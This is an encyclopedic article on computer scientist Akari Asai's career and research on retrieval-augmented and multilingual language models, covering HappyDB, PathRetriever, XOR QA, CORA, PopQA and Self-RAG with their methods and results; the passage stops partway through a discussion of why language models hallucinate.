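# Akari Asai: career and research on retrieval-augmented language models

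## From economics to computer science in Tokyo, 2015 to 2019

Akari Asai is a Japanese computer scientist who works on natural language processing, mainly on language models that search a body of text before they answer. She received her PhD from the University of Washington in 2025 under Hannaneh Hajishirzi and then worked as a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In July 2025 she announced that she would join Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as an assistant professor in autumn 2026.

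A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. When a user asks, "In what year did Tesla die?", a model with no page to consult answers from parametric knowledge, the information it memorised in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It will probably give the correct answer, 1943, if the inventor's biography appeared often enough in the training text. Otherwise it may give a wrong year, such as 1945, just as fluently. Researchers call such an error a hallucination, meaning a statement that is false or that the model's sources do not support. *Working to solve global problems* (2025), an article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, also applies the word to nonsensical responses.

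A retrieval-augmented language model draws on a datastore, a collection of text such as the whole of Wikipedia. A retriever compares the question with the passages in the datastore and picks the most relevant one, such as the sentence that gives Nikola Tesla's date of death. The system adds that passage to the model's input, and the model generates its answer from the question and the passage together. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. According to MIT Technology Review's 2024 profile *Akari Asai*, it is attractive because the model can use new information without further training and can show the evidence for an answer. The answer still depends on the retrieved passage, and a page about Tesla the car company would not help here.

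### The change of field

The Allen School's *Lost in translation no more* recounts that Asai had taken no computing classes before she entered the University of Tokyo, where she enrolled in economics and business courses, and that she first encountered computer science while studying abroad at the University of California, Berkeley. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists the Berkeley year as August 2015 to May 2016, in an exchange programme of the political science department. At Berkeley she built a platform to connect local volunteers with organisations that respond to emergencies. She changed her major midway through her degree. She told the Allen School that she wished she had discovered the subject earlier, and that "My own situation made me realize the importance of information access for everyone."

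Asai finished her degree in information and communication engineering in March 2019, under Kiyoharu Aizawa. Her thesis was on depth estimation (working out how far away the things in an image are), not language, and explored how a model could also report how uncertain each estimate was. *Statement of Purpose (Draft)*, her application for doctoral study, describes a model that learns depth and uncertainty as two related tasks, with new loss functions (the formulas that score a model's errors during training) for uncertainty. She reported state-of-the-art accuracy on two standard depth benchmarks, KITTI and NYU Depth. The thesis won the department's prize for the best of its year, and she graduated first in a class of 133, or 139 according to *Awards*, a list on her website.

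### Search engines and happy moments

Her first internship was as an engineer at Google Japan, from June to October 2016. She worked on the part of Google's iPhone search app that answers transit questions, such as how to get to Narita Airport. In her application, Asai wrote that this job got her interested in natural language processing. She also wrote that she learned there that the data needed to build such systems was plentiful in English but scarce in Japanese, a problem she would work on for years.

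Asai at first wanted to be a software engineer. When Scallan (2026) asked her ten years later, in *Interview with Akari Asai*, whether she had always been set on research, she answered "not at all". She had enjoyed contributing to products with millions or even billions of users, but she came to wish that she and her colleagues could share their discoveries inside the company more openly, and she wanted to work on problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. She traces her later commitment to open models to the same wish to share more openly. Unlike this recollection, the application she wrote at the time emphasizes helping people find information and becoming a professor who trains other researchers.

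Asai began moving towards research at Megagon Labs, then named the Recruit Institute of Technology, where she was a research intern with Alon Halevy from March to May 2017. The laboratory was building a journal app in which users would describe in their own words what had made them happy. The app was meant to identify the activities and the people involved from the text, and eventually to suggest other activities. The team found little research on extracting this information from short, informal sentences, so it collected a corpus and made it freely available.

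Asai, Evensen and colleagues (2018) collected 100,922 descriptions of happy moments for *HappyDB* from 10,843 people between March and June 2017. They recruited contributors through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Half of the descriptions cover the past 24 hours, and half cover the past three months. Typical entries describe a hug from a son or a fortieth push-up.

Before the main collection, the team tested its instructions on batches of 300 moments. When the instructions included five examples of good answers, words from those examples made up about 6 per cent of what the workers wrote, compared with 3.5 per cent in a batch without them, so the team dropped the examples. The team also had to account for misspellings, since "son" at first seemed to occur more often than "daughter" only because people misspell "daughter" more.

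The team also wanted to sort the moments into seven categories, such as achievement, affection and exercise. Five workers labelled each of 15,000 moments, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three workers agreed on. They then trained a simple classifier based on word counts. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 92 for affection but only 54 for "enjoy the moment", a category with no distinctive vocabulary. Asai and colleagues concluded that the problem needed deeper methods than word counts.

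Megagon Labs says the corpus is meant for understanding the causes of happiness that text can reveal. The paper is more cautious. A person who writes "I had dinner with my husband" may have enjoyed the food, the company or an evening without the children, and the sentence doesn't show which. The contributors were also 86 per cent American and mostly between 20 and 40 years old. Researchers built a shared task on the corpus for the 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the data visualisation site FlowingData used it for a graphic, *What Makes People the Most Happy*.

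### Reading Japanese by way of English

Back in Tokyo, Asai worked on the shortage of Japanese data she had noticed at Google, in a project under Yoshimasa Tsuruoka. The task was extractive reading comprehension, in which a system receives a paragraph and a question and marks the part of the paragraph that answers it. English had a large training set for this, SQuAD, made of questions people had written about Wikipedia paragraphs, but most other languages had none. In *Multilingual Extractive Reading Comprehension by Runtime Machine Translation*, Asai, Eriguchi and colleagues (2018) built a system that needs no reading-comprehension training data in the new language, because it does the reading in English.

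It works in three steps, each carried out when the question arrives.

1. A translation model turns both the Japanese paragraph and the Japanese question into English. As it produces each English word, the model computes attention weights over the Japanese words. The weight α(i, j) lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how much Japanese word i contributed to English word j. The system keeps these weights.
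2. An English reading model, trained on SQuAD, gives every word of the translated paragraph a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being its end. The system picks the start s and end e for which the product of the two probabilities is highest, provided that s does not come after e.
3. For each English word j in the answer, the system finds the Japanese word with the largest weight α(i, j). The final answer runs from the earliest of these Japanese words to the latest.

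In the Tesla case, the English reader might mark "1943" in the translated paragraph, and the weights would show where the year appears in the Japanese text. The system never translates the answer itself. The obvious alternative, back-translation, was weaker because it finds an answer in English and then has to translate it back into Japanese. In an example from Asai and her co-authors, the English reader correctly found the American space project Mercury, but Google Translate, given only that short phrase, rendered it in Japanese as a project about the chemical element.

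To test the method, the team had bilingual workers translate 327 SQuAD questions, with their paragraphs, into Japanese and French. The table gives two scores for each language. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| System | Japanese F1 | Japanese exact match | French F1 | French exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
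| Full method | 52.2 | 37.0 | 61.9 | 40.7 |
| Without repeating the 200 translated questions in training | 34.0 | 20.5 | 49.3 | 29.7 |
| Without those questions at all | 25.2 | 14.6 | 41.6 | 26.6 |
| Back-translation with Google Translate | 42.6 | 24.8 | 44.0 | 23.5 |

The full method beat back-translation by about 10 points of F1 in Japanese and 18 in French, even though it used the team's own translation model, which was weaker than Google Translate. On the Japanese questions, the team's model scored 23 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and Google Translate scored 38.

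The team had trained its translator on a million sentence pairs from Wikipedia, where only about one sentence in a thousand is a question. The translator therefore tended to turn questions into statements. It translated the Tesla question as "tesla died in a year", which was of little use to the English reading model. To fix this, the team had people translate 200 English questions by hand and repeated each one ten times in the training data. Without the repetition, the Japanese system falls below the baseline, as the middle rows of the table show. The method therefore needs some human work in every new language, though far less than a full training set would take.

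Part of the margin over back-translation also comes from the scoring. Only 44 per cent of the baseline's Japanese answers appeared word for word in the paragraph, and some of the rest were variant wordings, which exact match counts as wrong. The system's scores were modest compared with the F1 of 83 that the same English reader reached on the original English questions. Asai and colleagues took 100 questions that the reader could answer in English, and the system got 49 wrong in Japanese and 28 in French. A bad translation of the question contributed to more than half of these failures.

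Asai submitted the paper to NAACL 2019, a leading computational linguistics conference, but her CV still lists it as a preprint. Other researchers soon took up the problem, and *Cross-Lingual Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) describes her method and reports state-of-the-art results on the Japanese and French test sets. In these test sets, each question is in the same language as its paragraph. During her doctorate, Asai also studied cross-lingual question answering, which means answering a question in one language from documents in another.

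### Beijing, Seattle and the arrival of BERT

From September 2018 to January 2019, Asai was an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, where she worked with Nan Duan and Duyu Tang on bringing outside knowledge into question-answering systems. She wrote in her application that models that did well on data sets like SQuAD were often exploiting surface cues, such as words shared by the question and the paragraph. She described three difficulties in going further: retrieving the right knowledge from a vast amount of data, connecting it to the text the system is reasoning about, and using ordinary prose to supplement databases of facts, which are precise but have many gaps. She had therefore identified retrieval as a research problem before she began her doctorate.

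By then she had funding for study abroad. In July 2017 Google gave her its Women Techmakers scholarship, formerly named after the computer scientist Anita Borg. By Asai's count, 25,000 people applied. In November 2018 the Nakajima Foundation, which supports Japanese students at foreign universities, awarded her its doctoral scholarship. It paid up to 3 million yen a year in tuition for two years, 200,000 yen a month for four years and a single payment of 500,000 yen, or at most 16.1 million yen. In March 2019 she received a Young Researcher Award at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. She had visited the University of Washington in September 2018, and her application singled out Hajishirzi's research on question answering. She started there in September 2019.

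Until then, she told Scallan, researchers had designed new network architectures and trained a separate model for each task. BERT, a language model Google had recently released, replaced this with two stages. In pre-training, the model learned to fill in words blanked out of ordinary text, which needs no human labelling. In fine-tuning, researchers briefly continued the training on a smaller set of examples for the task at hand, such as the questions in SQuAD. Asai's 2018 system fell between the two approaches. Its English reader had an architecture designed for reading comprehension, but it also used word representations from ELMo, an earlier pre-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

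Larger models followed that performed many tasks well without fine-tuning. Jungo Kasai (笠井), who had begun his doctorate in the same department a year before Asai and would become one of her co-authors, recalls the period in *卒業報告書*, a graduation report. He judges those five years perhaps the most turbulent in the field's history, with ELMo and BERT at the start and then GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT coming in like a tsunami.

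## Answering questions across documents and languages at the University of Washington, 2019 to 2022

Asai began her doctorate under Hannaneh Hajishirzi in September 2019, during an internship at Salesforce Research, the business software company's laboratory. Her CV dates the internship from April 2019 to August 2020. She worked there with Caiming Xiong, Richard Socher, and Kazuma Hashimoto, who had co-written her 2018 paper on translating questions at runtime. The system in that paper was given the paragraph that held the answer, but the new one had to find the text itself, and some questions required it to find two texts.

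### Questions that need two documents

"Which river flows through the city where Nikola Tesla studied engineering?" is what researchers call a multi-hop question. Tesla's biography names the city, Graz in Austria, and the article on Graz names the river, the Mur. A retriever will easily find the biography because the question contains the name "Tesla". It will probably miss the passage about Graz, because the only words that passage shares with the question are common ones such as "river" and "city", which appear in thousands of other passages.

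Asai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering*, used the existing links between Wikipedia articles. Their system, PathRetriever, treats every paragraph as a point in a graph, connected to the other paragraphs of its own article and to those of every article it links to. The graph for English Wikipedia has 32.7 million paragraphs and 205.4 million connections.

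1. A keyword search that gives rare words more weight, TF-IDF, picks the starting candidates, usually 500 paragraphs.
2. BERT reads the question together with each candidate paragraph i and turns the pair into a vector w(i). A recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state as it moves through a sequence, holds a vector h(t) that reflects the paragraphs chosen before step t. The probability of choosing paragraph i is σ(w(i)·h(t) + b), where b is a learned constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
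3. The network updates its state with the chosen paragraph. The next candidates are the paragraphs linked from it, plus the best one that the system passed over. Once the system has chosen Tesla's biography, the Graz article becomes a candidate even though it barely resembles the question.
4. The path ends when the network chooses a stop symbol. The system follows several paths at once, scores each by multiplying its probabilities, and keeps the best eight.

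A second BERT model, the reader, then takes all the paragraphs of each path as one continuous text. It estimates the probability that the path contains the answer, selects the best of the eight paths and marks the answer in it. For one test question about English football, the retriever ranked a wrong path first, but the reader chose the correct one, which led from Wigan Athletic's 2017–18 season to the EFL Cup.

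The main test was HotpotQA, a set of questions that each come with two paragraphs of evidence. In its harder version, the system has to search all of Wikipedia. PathRetriever scored 73.3 F1 and 60.5 exact match on the development questions, 14.5 and 14.0 points above the best published system, Semantic Retrieval. Some of this lead came from using a large version of BERT as the reader. With a smaller version, F1 was 65.8.

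The recurrent network was the most important part of the retriever. When Asai and her co-authors removed it and scored each paragraph independently, exact match fell from 59.5 to 42.1 in a setting with 100 starting paragraphs. Replacing Wikipedia's links with software that recognises names in the text and connects them to articles lowered the score by only 2.2 points. The initial keyword search was a weakness on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that share fewer words with the passages that answer them. PathRetriever reached 32.6 exact match there, slightly below the 33.3 of ORQA, which learned its retrieval from data.

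The paper appeared at ICLR 2020, a leading machine learning conference, just as the pandemic began. Salesforce soon built a search engine for coronavirus research that used an adapted PathRetriever, according to both Asai's CV and the Allen School. In *CO-Search*, Esteva, Kale and colleagues (2020), including Hashimoto and Socher, trained a multi-hop model on HotpotQA and then on biomedical questions. The model picks sets of paragraphs, and a reader model extracts possible answers from them. The engine then ranks papers, multiplying a paper's score by 1.1 for each of these answers it contains.

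CO-Search ranked first among fully automatic systems on data from the first two rounds of TREC-COVID, a public competition for such engines, when the scoring counted only papers that experts had judged. Against all systems and with all papers included, it ranked as low as 21st on some measures in the first round, and third or better in the second. The collection it searched had grown from 128,000 papers to more than 400,000 by the time Esteva, Kale and colleagues published *COVID-19 information retrieval with deep-learning based semantic search* (2021).

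Asai also drew on Wikipedia's links in two projects led by Ikuya Yamada of the Japanese company Studio Ousia, which represent entities (people, places, works and so on) as single units. Ordinary language models split a name such as "The Lord of the Rings" into pieces, and guessing "Rings" from the other words teaches a model little about the book. *Wikipedia2Vec* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2018) introduced a tool that places related words and entities close together in one vector space, with ready-made vectors for 12 languages. *LUKE* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2020) introduced a BERT-like model with separate tokens for the 500,000 entities linked most often in Wikipedia. During training, the team hid 15 per cent of the words and entities, and the model had to recover each hidden entity whole. LUKE set records on five data sets. On CoNLL-2003, a test of finding names in news text, it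 scored 94.3 F1 against the previous best of 93.5, and without the entity tokens it scored 92.9.

### Questions with no answer in their own language

HotpotQA and Natural Questions are in English. In Japanese, a search can fail for a more basic reason, which is that the Japanese Wikipedia may not contain the answer. In *XOR QA*, Asai, Kasai and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about what the American politician Ron Paul studied as an undergraduate. The Japanese article on him does not mention his degree, while the English one says it was in biology. They attribute such gaps to information scarcity, meaning that many languages have few articles of any kind, and information asymmetry, meaning that editors tend to write less about topics from other cultures. English has gaps too. For example, only the Japanese Wikipedia explains where Kenso Hayami learned to reel silk.

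Most multilingual test sets of the time consisted of questions translated from English, many of them about American sport and politics. The team instead started from TyDi QA, in which native speakers had written down things they wanted to know. It took questions in Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu for which annotators had found no answer in the same language. Professional translators translated the questions into English, and paid workers looked for answers in English Wikipedia. Google supplied up to ten articles per question, or 387 paragraphs on average, and PathRetriever selected five paragraphs to show first. About 30 per cent of the answers came from the other paragraphs, so the workers were not simply accepting the system's selection. Students then checked the answers, and translators translated the answers to the evaluation questions back into the original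 language.

The resulting data set, XOR-TyDi QA, contains 40,398 questions, and the workers found a short answer to 19,859 of them. By the team's count, adding answers from English Wikipedia raised the share of TyDi QA questions with a short answer from 50 to 72 per cent. In Bengali the share rose from 42 to 82 per cent, but in Telugu only from 28 to 44. Many Telugu questions are about details such as the postal code of a local district, which English Wikipedia rarely gives.

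In the hardest of the team's three tasks, a system has to answer in the language of the question without knowing whether the answer is in English Wikipedia or in that language's own. The best baseline, which combined Google's search engine, Google Translate and an English retriever, scored 18.7 F1. When the team replaced Google Translate with its own translation model, the average fell to 13.7, and the Telugu score fell from 13.6 to 1.7. That model had learned Telugu from only 114,000 pairs of sentences.

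Asai and colleagues also measured retrieval separately by checking whether the answer appeared in the first 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of the English text a system returned.

| How the retriever handled the question | Average of seven languages (%) | Telugu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation into English | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Google Translate | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| The team's translation model | 50.0 | 22.7 |
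| No translation, multilingual retriever | 48.0 | 44.9 |

A multilingual retriever that skipped translation was the weakest option on average, but in Telugu it found almost twice as many answers as the team's translation model did. Asai's 2018 method had depended on translation, and these results gave her a reason to look for one that did not.

### One model for many languages

In *One Question Answering Model for Many Languages with Cross-lingual Dense Passage Retrieval* (NeurIPS 2021), Asai, Yu and colleagues presented CORA, a system that answers questions in many languages. Asai was mentoring the second author, Xinyan Yu, who was then an undergraduate. CORA uses one retriever and one generator for all languages, and its datastore holds 43.6 million passages from Wikipedia in 13 languages.

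The retriever uses multilingual BERT to turn each question and each passage into a vector of 768 numbers. The inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) measures how relevant the passage is. A Japanese question can therefore match an English passage without sharing a single word with it. During training, the retriever sees a question vector q, the vector p⁺ of a passage that answers it, and vectors p⁻ of passages that do not. It minimises

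−log [ exp(q·p⁺) / ( exp(q·p⁺) + Σ exp(q·p⁻) ) ],

which is small when the right passage scores far above the wrong ones. The generator, built on the multilingual model mT5, then reads the question and the retrieved passages and writes the answer in the language of the question.

Training a retriever like this requires questions in one language paired with passages in many others, and hardly any such data existed. The available datasets paired questions with passages either in English or in the same language as the question. A retriever trained only on these often returned irrelevant passages in the question's language or a similar one. The team therefore had CORA generate more training data from what it had already learned.

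After a first round of training, the retriever searches all 13 Wikipedias for passages that might answer the training questions. Wikipedia's links between languages supply more candidates. If the answer to an English question is in the English article on Nikola Tesla, for example, the links lead to the articles on Tesla in other languages. The links can also provide a translation of the answer if it has its own article, as a person or a city usually does. The generator then tries to answer the question from each candidate passage. If its answer matches the known one, the passage becomes a positive example; if not, it becomes a negative one. This keeps passages that mention the right name by chance out of the positive examples. The retriever then trains again on the enlarged set. The team ran this cycle twice, using no human labels for the new examples and no translation system.

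The table compares F1 scores on the hardest XOR-TyDi QA task. The last column is for mT5 answering from parametric knowledge alone.

| Language | CORA | Google search and translation | mT5 without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 59.8 | 31.5 | 14.9 |
| Bengali | 40.4 | 19.0 | 10.0 |
| Finnish | 42.2 | 18.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese | 44.5 | 8.8 | 22.2 |
| Korean | 27.1 | 20.1 | 9.4 |
| Russian | 45.9 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
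| Telugu | 44.7 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| Average | 43.5 | 18.7 | 13.8 |

The second test, MKQA, consists of Google queries translated from English into 25 other languages. Without training on MKQA data, CORA averaged 21.8 F1, compared with 17.1 for a system that translated each question into English and the answer back. The two tests together cover 28 languages, counting simplified, traditional and Hong Kong Chinese separately. CORA scored highest in all of them except English and Arabic, and in Arabic it fell behind only on MKQA.

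Further experiments support the design. Without the training data CORA generated itself, F1 fell by 3.5 points on XOR-TyDi QA and by 5 on a sample of MKQA. When CORA could search only English Wikipedia, it lost 12.3 points on XOR-TyDi QA but just 1.8 on MKQA, whose questions originally came from English speakers. A Spanish speaker also checked the Spanish passages that CORA had retrieved for 25 Norwegian questions and judged them relevant in 96 per cent of cases.

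CORA led in 26 languages but still answered poorly in some of them. On MKQA, it scored 8.5 in Thai, where the next best system had 8.3, 5.8 in Khmer, and between 5.2 and 6.7 in the three forms of Chinese. Retrieval caused much of the trouble. At least one of the top ten passages contained the answer, in any language, for only 25 per cent of the Khmer questions, compared with 63 per cent of the Malay ones. Neither language had training data, but Malay uses the Latin alphabet and is closely related to Indonesian, which was in the datastore. When the team removed the Indonesian, Spanish and Swedish passages, the Malay score fell by 3.4 points. A language without training data thus gained most if it had a close relative with a large Wikipedia. CORA also sometimes gave the correct answer in the wrong language, which accounted for 18 per cent of the Japanese errors sampled.

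Asai continued this work as lead organiser of the first Workshop on Multilingual Information Access, in July 2022, and of its shared task, a competition in 16 languages. *Multilingual Open QA on the MIA Shared Task* (2025) credits CORA with the first single retriever to work across languages without translation. The paper proposes a model that compares the words of the question directly with those of the passage, which CORA cannot do because it turns the question and the passage into vectors separately.

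### Equal access to information

From June to December 2021, Asai interned at the Allen Institute for AI with Hajishirzi and Matt Gardner. The three wrote a paper on training a generator to judge whether each retrieved passage supports the answer. She returned to this problem in Self-RAG in 2023.

In *Scalable Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Information Access for Everyone*, a research statement from this period, Asai described her long-term goal as models that offer everyone "equal access to the valuable information they need". She objected that researchers often built language technology only for English. According to the Allen School's 2022 article on her work, nearly 1.5 billion of the world's almost 8 billion people speak English, and there are more than 7,100 languages. XOR-TyDi QA covers seven languages, which its makers acknowledged was a very limited subset.

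Asai saw the cost of computing as another barrier. With Yamada and Hajishirzi, she cut the storage a neural retriever needs from 60 gigabytes to 2. In another project, ATTEMPT, she and her co-authors adapted large models to new tasks by adjusting less than one per cent of the parameters that full fine-tuning changes, with equal or better results.

The gap between languages persisted after 2022. On the *Publications* page of her website, Asai describes BUFFET, a 2024 benchmark that covers 54 languages. When both were given the same few examples, ChatGPT did worse on it than a much smaller mT5 model, particularly in languages with little training data.

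In 2022 Asai received an IBM PhD Fellowship, a competitive award for doctoral students working on subjects of interest to the company. She planned to combine her projects into a single lightweight retriever and generator that could reason over many kinds of sources. The same year she took part in EECS Rising Stars, an annual workshop that prepares women and other under-represented groups in electrical engineering and computer science for academic careers.

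## Why she argued that larger models would not stop hallucination, 2022 to 2025

CORA, with its datastore, had scored far higher than mT5 using parametric knowledge alone, but a much larger model might have closed that gap. From 2022, Asai argued that more parameters and training text would not overcome language models' limitations with long-tail knowledge, the facts about little-known subjects that rarely appear in training text. Her doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Scaling* (Asai, 2025), describes a prevailing belief among researchers that such scaling would eventually overcome many of the models' limitations.

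### What models memorise

Asai tested the belief with Alex Mallen, an undergraduate she mentored and with whom she shared first authorship. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) appeared at ACL 2023, a leading computational linguistics conference. It introduced PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. The team took facts from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object, such as Louisiana, capital, Baton Rouge. They turned the facts into questions using a fixed template for each of 16 relationships, and measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

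The ten models came from the OPT, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 families and had between 1.3 billion and about 175 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer. GPT-3 answered 35 per cent of the questions correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model, with 20 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent. Nearly all the improvement with size was on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15 per cent, the 20-billion model scored 16 per cent, and GPT-3, with roughly thirty times as many parameters as the smallest of the three, scored 19 per cent. Even these low scores include some guesses, since a person's or place's name often hints at a country, and "red" is a good guess for a colour.

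The team then added one Wikipedia passage to each question. With Contriever, a neural retriever, GPT-3 gained about 7 points. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model with Contriever beat GPT-3 without retrieval. But a breakdown of GPT-3's answers shows that the passages also made some answers worse.

| GPT-3's answer was correct | Share of questions (%) | Passage contained the answer (%) |
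|---|---|---|
| With and without retrieval | 24 | 83 |
| Only with retrieval | 17 | 88 |
| Only without retrieval | 10 | 14 |
| In neither case | 49 | 11 |

Retrieval corrected 17 per cent of the answers and made another 10 per cent wrong. Without retrieval, GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of the film *Black*. When the retriever supplied a biography of an American director called Noel Black, GPT-3 changed its answer to "Noel Black".

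These losses occurred mainly on questions about popular subjects, which large models had already memorised. Mallen and Asai therefore proposed adaptive retrieval, which searches only when a subject's popularity falls below a threshold set for each type of relationship. Suppose the threshold for film directors is 5,000 page views a month, and *Black* is above it while *The White Suit*, a Serbian film, is below it. The system answers the question about *Black* from parametric knowledge and avoids the misleading biography. GPT-3 alone named the wrong director for *The White Suit*, but the rule triggers a search, and the retrieved passage leads the model to the correct answer, Lazar Ristovski.

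The team chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on 75 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this over 100 random splits. The best version scored 46.5 per cent, 5.3 points above any system that treated all questions alike. It had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering questions about popular subjects. Another version used a keyword retriever, searched for only 40 per cent of the questions and cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half. Small models gained little because they had memorised so few answers that they almost always needed to search. The rule also requires the subject's page views and the type of relationship, which PopQA provides but an ordinary user's question does not.

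### Who showed it first

Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in 2020, training a retriever and a generator together, and in 2021 Kurt Shuster and colleagues published *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. *When Not to Trust Language Models* cites both papers, but press profiles have wrongly called it the first to show that retrieval reduces hallucination.

In her dissertation, Asai calls her work with Mallen one of the earliest large-scale studies of hallucination and the first to introduce adaptive RAG. Earlier researchers, using a different kind of model, had studied when to consult a datastore for each token. Mallen and Asai instead made the choice once per question, and they added retrieval to existing models without further training. At about the same time, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues reported a finding similar to theirs about popularity, showing that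 accuracy rises with how often the subject and the answer occur together in the training text.

### Self-RAG

Adaptive retrieval could skip a search, but when it did search, the model received the retrieved passage whether or not it was useful. In *Self-RAG* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), Asai, Wu and colleagues trained the model itself to judge when to search and whether the results helped. While generating text, a Self-RAG model also produces reflection tokens, special vocabulary items that record four kinds of judgement.

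| Kind of token | What the model judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether a search would help | Yes, no, or continue with the same passage |
| Relevance | Whether the passage helps with the request | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage backs up the sentence | Fully, partially or not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the response helps the user | 1 to 5 |

Ordinary text contains no such tokens, so the team had to add them to the training data.

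1. GPT-4 labelled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of token.
2. The team trained a smaller model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to reproduce these labels. This critic agreed with GPT-4 more than 90 per cent of the time on most kinds.
3. The critic went through 150,000 pairs of instructions and responses, adding reflection tokens. Where it judged that a search would help, a retriever inserted passages.
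4. The generator, a Llama 2 model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, learned to predict both the responses and the tokens. The training excluded the retrieved passages from the loss, so the model did not learn to reproduce them.

After training, the generator no longer needs the critic. Before each sentence, it computes the probability that a search would help. In most of the tests, a probability above 0.2 triggered one. The model then writes a candidate sentence from each retrieved passage and gives it the score

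p + 1.0 × s(relevance) + 1.0 × s(support) + 0.5 × s(usefulness).

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, and each s is the probability of the best value of that token, divided by the total probability of all its values. The system keeps the two best sequences as it goes and returns the better one at the end.

Suppose a user asks how the American states got their names, an example from the paper. From a passage on the subject, the model writes that eleven states are named after individual people. If p is 0.4 and the s values are 0.9 for relevance, 0.8 for support and 0.6 for usefulness, which has half the weight of the other two, the sentence scores 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.4. From a passage on popular baby names in Texas, the model writes that Texas is named after a Native American tribe. This sentence may be more probable, with p at 0.5, but if relevance and support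 are 0.1 each and usefulness is the same, it scores only 1.0. Users can change the weights without retraining the model. In the team's tests, a higher weight for support made citations more accurate and the writing less fluent.

The table gives the main results. The PopQA column covers 1,399 questions about subjects with fewer than 100 page views a month. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, PubHealth contains health claims to verify, and ARC contains school science questions. The last column is for ASQA, a test with long answers, and gives the percentage of citations that fully supported the claim.

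| System | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, same training examples, ordinary retrieval | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 5.0 |
| ChatGPT | 29.3 | 74.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 | – |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 50.8 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 75.3 | 65.1 |

Self-RAG's lead over the Llama 2 model in the third row shows that its gains did not come only from the choice of training examples. ChatGPT's results repeat the pattern from PopQA on a larger scale: retrieval raised its score by more than 21 points on obscure subjects but lowered it by 9 on trivia and 15 on health claims. ChatGPT without retrieval still beat the small Self-RAG models on TriviaQA and ARC, and on ASQA, ChatGPT with retrieval included more of the correct short answers, 40.7 per cent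 against 31.7 for Self-RAG 13B. A support token records only whether a sentence agrees with its passage, so a false sentence can score highly if its passage makes the same false claim. Asai and colleagues warned that the system could still produce claims its citations did not fully support.

Self-RAG remains a common point of comparison. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) uses it as a strong baseline for obscure facts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it alongside CRAG, a later method that grades the retrieved documents and searches the web if none is good enough.

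### Meta and the trillion-token datastore

Asai also worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, where Wen-tau Yih, a co-author of the 2020 paper that introduced RAG, mentored her for about two years. She built TART, a retriever that follows a written instruction about what kind of text to find, with Yih, Patrick Lewis, Timo Schick, Xilun Chen, Gautier Izacard and Sebastian Riedel. She and Yih also worked on DRAGON, a retriever designed to handle many kinds of queries, and co-wrote a position paper, *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024).

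Until then, most systems of this kind had searched only Wikipedia, a few billion tokens of text. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), including Asai, built an open datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, for their NeurIPS paper *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. With it, Llama 2 7B's score on TriviaQA rose from 64.1 to 77.0 per cent, and fewer than 100 billion tokens of the datastore were enough for it to beat the 13-billion-parameter version without retrieval. Indexing text takes less computation than training on it, because a small retriever of 177 million parameters processes each token once, while training a language model also requires a backward pass through a much larger network. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 7-billion-parameter model on a token takes about 120 times as many operations as indexing it. But retrieval adds computation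 to every later question, since the system has to search and the model has to process a longer input. Retrieval also helped less with questions that called for reasoning. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Llama 2 7B's score rose only from 45.8 to 49.3 per cent and did not overtake the larger model's.

### Missing knowledge or rewarded guessing

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offered a different diagnosis. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models hallucinate because training and testing reward guessing. Their account begins with pre-training, for which they prove a lower bound on errors:

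error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

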